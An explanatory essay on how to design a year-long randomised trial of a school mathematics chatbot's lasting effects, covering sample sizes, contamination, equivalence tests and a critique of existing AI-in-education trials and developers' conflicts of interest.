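In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford's SCALE Initiative counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence about generative AI in education. The follow-up tests that showed a gain had lasted were given between three days and a week after students used the AI. Nobody has yet run a trial that would show how the algebra student does a year later. Suppose a team could give schools a chatbot for one year and keep testing the students for a year afterwards.

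### The question and the groups

A trial needs a more specific question than "Does AI harm thinking?" It could, for example, compare 13-year-olds who have a general-purpose chatbot for mathematics during a school year with pupils who keep their usual tools, using a supervised algebra test six months after the school takes the chatbot away.

The team randomly assigns classes to three groups. Pupils in the ordinary-chatbot classes can ask for anything, including full answers. The hint-only classes use the same model, instructed not to give answers, and the remaining classes keep the textbook and websites they had before. The team mainly compares the ordinary chatbot with the usual tools, because most schools face that choice. The hint-only classes are there to help explain the result.

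Assigning pupils one by one would be more efficient, but pupils in the same class share passwords, and a teacher can't easily plan a lesson around a tool that half of them don't have.

### How many pupils it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant result if the true effect has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

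n = 16 / d².

A trial has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Reaching significance takes 1.96 standard errors, and another 0.84 keeps the chance of missing that threshold to one in five. With n people in each group, the standard error of the standardized effect d is about √(2/n), so d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 15.7 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.45, as in Liu's first experiment, takes about 80 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600. The immediate losses of about 0.2 in the large experiments would probably shrink over six months, so the team should plan for a smaller effect. In the pandemic studies, a loss of 0.12 was roughly 30% of a year's progress, so a loss of 0.1 is about a quarter of a school year's progress, which most parents would want to know about.

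Assigning whole classes makes the trial much bigger. Classmates share a teacher and often a similar level of ability, so testing a 25th pupil in one class adds less information than testing a pupil from somewhere else. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of pupils per class and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and an ICC of 0.15, the factor is 4.6.

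| True effect (d) | Pupils per group, assigned one by one | Whole classes | Whole classes, and many controls use AI anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 80 | 360 | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,800 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 7,400 | 82,000 |

Testing pupils before the trial starts reduces the number needed. If scores on this test correlate at 0.7 with scores on the later test, they account for about half of the variation in the later scores (0.7² = 0.49), so the trial needs about half as many pupils. For an effect of 0.1, that means 3,800 pupils per group, or about 150 classes. Three groups would take 450 classes, which is too many for most university teams but possible for a government.

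### A control group that uses AI anyway

The last column of the table is there because pupils can use a chatbot without their school's permission. By early 2024, 90% of upper-secondary students in Estonia had used AI for learning, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), which funds trials in English schools, cites a survey in which two thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning.

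Suppose 90% of pupils in the ordinary-chatbot classes and 60% of the controls use a chatbot. If using one lowers a pupil's score by 0.2, the chatbot classes lose 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average and the controls lose 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The measured gap is 0.06, or 30% of the true effect. Since the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the measured effect, it grows by a factor of 1 / 0.3², or about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would then take 82,000 pupils per group.

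Supervision can keep the groups apart for a short time, as it did in the Middlebury labs, but nobody can watch pupils for a year.

#### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

When researchers can't control who uses an AI, they can use an encouragement design, in which everyone has access and a randomly chosen group is encouraged to use it. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, did this in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, where the rules prohibited restricting access to a chatbot built for the course. A random third of the students got three emails recommending the chatbot before the midterm exam. About 51% of the students who weren't emailed used it, and the emails raised use by 11 percentage points.

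The intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being sent the emails, was 0.053 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12. To estimate the effect of using the chatbot, we divide both numbers by the increase in use, 0.112. This gives an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.6 to 2.5, which is too wide to rule out large effects in either direction. With a difference in use of only 11 percentage points, a trial needs about 80 times as many people for the same precision as one in which everyone follows their assignment.

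The divided figure also applies only to the people whose use the encouragement changed. In the 90% and 60% example, about 60% of pupils would use a chatbot in either group and 10% in neither, so the estimate describes the remaining 30%. Economists call this estimate a local average treatment effect. The keenest users, probably the ones parents worry about, are in the 60%, so the trial can't measure how AI affects them.

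The division is valid only if encouragement affects scores solely through use of the AI. An email that also reminds students to revise would violate this condition. The division also requires that nobody reacts to the email by avoiding the chatbot, which seems a safe enough assumption here.

Before the final exam, Gallegos ran a second experiment in the same course, emailing a random half of the students advice on using the chatbot as a tutor. The emails suggested working step by step, asking for practice questions and checking the answers. The advice raised exam results by an estimated 0.22 standard deviations, though the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or as high as 0.4. By then, 95% of the control group and a similar share of the advised group used some kind of AI for studying, so the experiment could detect an effect of the advice but not of AI. In addition, 35% of the control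 group reported receiving the advice, about half of them from classmates. Gallegos acknowledges that the emails may have changed how students studied in other ways, and good advice about practice questions would also help students working from a textbook.

The school trial should therefore randomise something that still differs between groups when everyone has AI. Giving some pupils full answers and others hints partly does this, though pupils given hints can get the answer from another chatbot at home. The team should also use an anonymous survey to ask pupils in all three groups how many hours they spend with AI, because whether they have used it at least once is a poor measure. In EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, 81% of the teachers encouraged to use a lesson-planning assistant used it at least once, but use then declined over ten weeks, and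 the comparison group was free to use other AI tools.

### Tests and dates

Pupils take a supervised algebra test in September, before anyone gets a chatbot. They take parallel versions in the week after access ends in June, then six months and a year later. The six-month score is the main outcome. After June, all three groups go back to the tools their school had before, although many pupils will still use chatbots at home. So the trial measures only what remains of a year with the school's chatbot, not the effect of AI on a whole childhood.

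To check for wider effects without tiring pupils, the team could give each pupil the algebra test and one of three extras, chosen at random: a set of three different reasoning tests, some long puzzles that show how soon people give up, or a page of AI answers with mistakes to find. The team could also ask pupils what they expect AI to do to them, which takes a minute. After the last test, a few pupils chosen at random could relearn a forgotten topic while the researchers record how many hours it takes.

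Some pupils will change schools. If families agree at the start, researchers can still look up those pupils' national exam results later.

A precise analysis plan has to be public before September. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* shows how much results can change when researchers revise an analysis. In the October 2026 version, the gain a week later is 0.21 standard deviations, down from 0.27 previously. The immediate gain is 0.28, so the advantage now seems to fade a little. The share of AI users classed as having the AI do the work fell from 32% to 9%, partly because the new version has a "mixed" category. The main conclusion survives these changes, but a borderline result might not have.

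### How to conclude that an effect is negligible

If the six-month gap isn't significant, the team can't conclude that chatbots are harmless. Gallegos's midterm result wasn't significant either, and it was compatible with a harm or a benefit large enough for any school to care about.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes that there is a meaningful effect unless the data rule it out. Before the trial, the team states the smallest effect that matters, in this case 0.1 in either direction. It then tests two claims, that the true effect is a loss of 0.1 or more and that it is a gain of 0.1 or more. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it concludes that the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided.

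An equivalence test needs about 17 / 0.1², or 1,700 people per group, for 80% power when the true effect is zero. That is slightly more than the 1,600 needed to detect an effect of 0.1. With whole classes and the September test, the equivalence test needs about 160 classes per group instead of 150, so it makes sense to plan a trial large enough for both.

The limit of 0.1 is debatable, and a team that wanted to declare chatbots safe could set it at 0.3 instead. The team would then need only a ninth as many pupils. Teachers and parents should have a say in the limit, and nobody should change it after seeing the results.

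With the limit fixed, the team can write down in advance what would count against each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary chatbot leaves a loss that matters | At six months, the interval for its gap with the usual tools lies entirely above −0.1 |
| An ordinary chatbot leaves a gain that matters | The same interval lies entirely below 0.1 |
| The chatbot makes no difference that matters | The interval lies entirely below −0.1 or entirely above 0.1 |
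| Any loss comes from getting full answers | The hint-only classes fall behind the usual tools by as much as the ordinary-chatbot classes |
| Any loss is temporary | After a year, the interval still lies entirely below −0.1 |

An interval from −0.14 to −0.02 would be evidence against a gain but would leave open whether the loss is large enough to matter. The researchers should write this interpretation into the plan, because after two years of work they will be strongly tempted to report the result as either a meaningful loss or no loss.

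### People who refuse to work without AI

Adults may be harder to study than schoolchildren. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools in early 2025. That August, it began a new experiment with 57 programmers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

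By then, some programmers didn't want to take part because half of their work would be without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The estimates now showed a speed-up of 18% among programmers from the first study and 4% among new recruits, but both intervals included no change. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI helped most.

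METR was measuring how fast people work with AI, but a trial of lasting effects would have a similar problem, because the people who refuse to give up AI may be those whose unaided skills have changed most. The results would then describe people who were never very dependent on it.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and also assigning each person to use AI for all their tasks or for none. The second change would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but more of them would probably refuse to take part. A less demanding trial could let everyone keep their AI but ask a random half to work without it one day a week. If unaided practice protects skills, that half should do better on a later test. The two groups' AI use would differ only a little, so the sample would have to be large, but far more people would agree to take part. It would also be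 worth paying people who refuse to join the trial a good fee to take a single unaided test, to see how they differ from everyone else.

### A chatbot that changes during the year

A chatbot that pupils get in September may be a different product by the time they lose it in June. Even short experiments have this problem. OpenAI says the Bocconi students used GPT-4o. Their experiment took place in November 2025, three months after the company released GPT-5.

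The team could keep the treatment constant by using one version of the chatbot all year, but that version would be out of date by the time anyone read the results, and pupils with something better at home might stop using it. Letting the chatbot update is more realistic. The comparison between groups would still be fair because classes were assigned at random, but the result would be an average effect across several versions.

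That average would be hard to interpret without a record of what changed. Every week, the team could give the chatbot the same 50 homework questions and count how often it gives the full answer. The developers of Estonia's school app do something like this, testing it continuously against 19 criteria for good tutoring, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. A second set of classes, starting a year later, would show whether the result holds for newer models. The comparison between hints and answers should also stay relevant longer than a finding about any one model.

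### Withholding a tool, or imposing one

A trial that gives a chatbot to some pupils at random risks withholding something helpful or giving them something harmful, but schools already take both risks. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) notes that New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students. While nobody knows which policy is better, assigning pupils at random is no more unfair than letting their address decide, and we would learn something from it.

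The usual way to reduce the unfairness is a waiting list. In EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, a trial due to start in 2027, the control group gets guidance on using the AI after the trial ends, and colleges get £100 if their teachers don't share it before then. Waiting lists are harder to use in a study of lasting effects. If the control classes got their chatbot as soon as the others lost it, the six-month test would compare pupils who had used it last year with pupils using it now. The control classes would have to wait two years, and schools might reasonably ask for something else in return, such as money for textbooks.

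Imposing a chatbot on younger children needs more justification because they have more basic skills left to learn. The chief operations officer of AI Leap, Estonia's national programme, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. AI Leap says it also had the University of Tartu's ethics centre assess the programme's risks, so that it could deal with problems while the programme was still developing.

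If the June test shows that the chatbot classes have fallen behind, the researchers face a harder problem. Teachers who know the result will go back over the material, which will shrink the effect the researchers want to follow. The researchers should still tell the schools, because a cleaner estimate doesn't justify letting children lose a term of mathematics. The later tests would then show how much of the loss remains after schools have tried to repair it, which is also useful to know.

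### How real projects compare

#### OpenAI's study-mode trial

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups could use versions of study mode, a setting that makes ChatGPT guide students instead of just answering. The control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. OpenAI compared everyone offered study mode with the control group, regardless of how much they used it in the 40-minute sessions.

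In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. This is a relative difference, so if the control group had averaged 60 points, the difference would be 9 points. In neuroscience, the difference was positive but indistinguishable from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

The control group and the intention-to-treat analysis were good choices. But a trial with 200 people offered study mode and 100 controls can reliably detect only effects of about 0.35 standard deviations or more, so the neuroscience result doesn't show that study mode made no difference. OpenAI also didn't report a later test, though it concluded that what matters is whether the gains last.

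#### The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

OpenAI responded by developing a set of measuring tools with the University of Tartu and SCALE. Automatic classifiers pick out "learning moments" in students' chats, and graders score how well each one went. Other graders follow the same student over time, looking for signs of persistence, motivation and planning. The suite also includes standard tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory, which students take through ChatGPT before, during and after the period of access. It can add exam scores where schools provide them.

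The chat measures could be very useful for explaining an effect. If the ordinary-chatbot classes fell behind, we could check whether the pupils who asked for answers in October were the ones who did badly in June. But the measures can't show that there is an effect, because a control group without ChatGPT produces no chats to grade. Persistence in a chat also may not predict persistence without a chatbot. A student might work through a long problem because the chatbot keeps encouraging them, then give up on a similar problem in an exam.

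One of the suite's measures, "productive engagement", is based partly on how often students have educational exchanges with the model. More exchanges could mean more learning or more dependence, and a company that benefits when people use its product has a reason to interpret them as learning. Supervised exam scores would be a much better main outcome.

#### Estonia

The suite's largest test is in Estonia, where nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 are due to take part over several months. AI Leap gives them an app adapted from ChatGPT to ask questions before it helps. Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the app, using standardised tests, chat logs and measures of motivation and persistence. Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education*, published that autumn,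 said only that the Tartu researchers had described their study of how AI affects cognition over time.

The number of students is impressive, but a lasting effect will be hard to find for two reasons. First, AI Leap offered the app to every upper-secondary school from the start, so there is no obvious group without it, and neither OpenAI nor Apolitical says what the control group gets. Second, between 64% and 90% of students already used commercial AI tools.

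Take-up was also low at first. By March 2026, two months after the launch, 7,700 students had activated accounts. Just under half of them, or a little under a fifth of all students, used the app each week. Some of the causes were practical. A visitor to five of the schools reports in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that the schools differed widely and that people at some could not even create an account.

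Suppose the researchers compared 10,000 students who were offered the app with 10,000 who were not. If they assigned students one by one, they could detect an average difference of 0.04, which corresponds to an effect of 0.2 on each user if a fifth of students use the app. If they assigned whole classes of 25 and had no baseline test, the effect on each user would have to be more than 0.4 for them to detect it. The largest trial in the field could therefore miss a loss twice as large as the one in Turkey.

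A comparison group is also becoming harder to find. In November 2026, Eurydice, the European Union's information network on education, reported that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational education.

#### The Renmin experiment

Chen and Yu (2025) registered *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, a trial at Renmin University of China with 600 people, half of whom are allowed to use a language model while they do a set of cognitive tasks. The main outcome is how well they do on those tasks, which measures aided performance, although the question in the summary is whether relying on AI affects people's independent performance.

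With 300 people per group, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.23, but Chen and Yu did not fill in the registry's box for the smallest detectable effect. They also gave a start date of 8 November 2025, almost a month before they registered the plan and obtained ethical approval. They may not have started then, since the registry still listed the trial as in development. A short unaided test at the end, repeated a month later, would bring the experiment much closer to testing what its title describes, at little extra cost.

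#### Three trials in English schools

The EEF announced three trials in November 2026 that come closer to the plan, though their follow-ups last weeks rather than months. All three are due in spring and summer 2027. In the first, in up to 63 schools, pupils aged 14 and 15 will revise science with a guided chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or no AI, and take an unaided test one or two weeks later. The second, in up to 20 schools, will test pupils on biology about three weeks after they learn it with or without AI, and will check how well they judge when to hand a task over to AI. The third, in up to 51 schools, covers six weeks of mathematics homework with Gemini.

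If the researchers keep a record of which pupils were in each group, someone could look up their national exam results a year or two later. A few weeks of using AI may be too little to have a detectable effect on those results, but checking would take little effort.

### Developers who test their own products

Developers are involved in much of this research, and their involvement is useful. They can switch a feature off for a random half of users, keep an old model running until a trial ends, and see what students asked. They can also fix a product that turns out to do harm, and OpenAI lists informing its product as one goal of its research network. Some developers publish unwelcome results, as Anthropic did with Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

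A company that runs a trial can choose the comparison, the outcome and when to announce the result. Those choices can make the product look better than it is, even if nobody falsifies anything. For example, OpenAI published its microeconomics result while the analysis was still under way.

The way a result is described can also make an effect seem larger. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a preregistered Google DeepMind trial in which 1,763 pupils at 12 schools had mathematics lessons with or without Gemini's Guided Learning for eight weeks. The Gemini group gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the other group, which is a good result. Ghahramani equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. By the conversion from the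 pandemic studies, the same gain would be about eight months of progress. Both conversions may be fair for their own schools, but "more than a year in eight weeks" suggests a far more powerful product than "0.258" does. Ghahramani also reports the less flattering finding that pupils who were already stronger gained most.

The education company Eedi has improved its trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that researchers recruited 165 students for Eedi's first trial of a Google model, with 91 in the control group. A comparison of that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.44 or more. The second trial, announced in Eedi's *Launched*, has 1,525 students in four groups and measures learning with a test from another company, Renaissance, so Eedi can't design the test to suit its own product.

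Academics also have a stake in the results. Gallegos both built and evaluated the chatbot. For the trial at 19 universities, Li and colleagues credit some contributors with recruiting participants, designing the AI tools and removing names from the student data, though another team member led audits of the data. SCALE is OpenAI's partner on the measurement suite. Its director, Susanna Loeb, appears in OpenAI's announcement and co-wrote the review of 52 papers. The review's conclusions are cautious, so there is no obvious sign that the partnership influenced them.

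It makes more sense to limit what developers control than to exclude them, which would mean losing their data and probably many of the trials. In the school trial, the developer would supply the chatbot, the chat logs and perhaps some of the money, paid in advance so that it couldn't stop the trial by withdrawing funds. A separate team would assign the classes, choose the tests and hold the scores, under a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. Accelerate, which had independent teams evaluate classroom AI tools in 2025–26, has similarly promised a summary of every study, including the disappointing ones.
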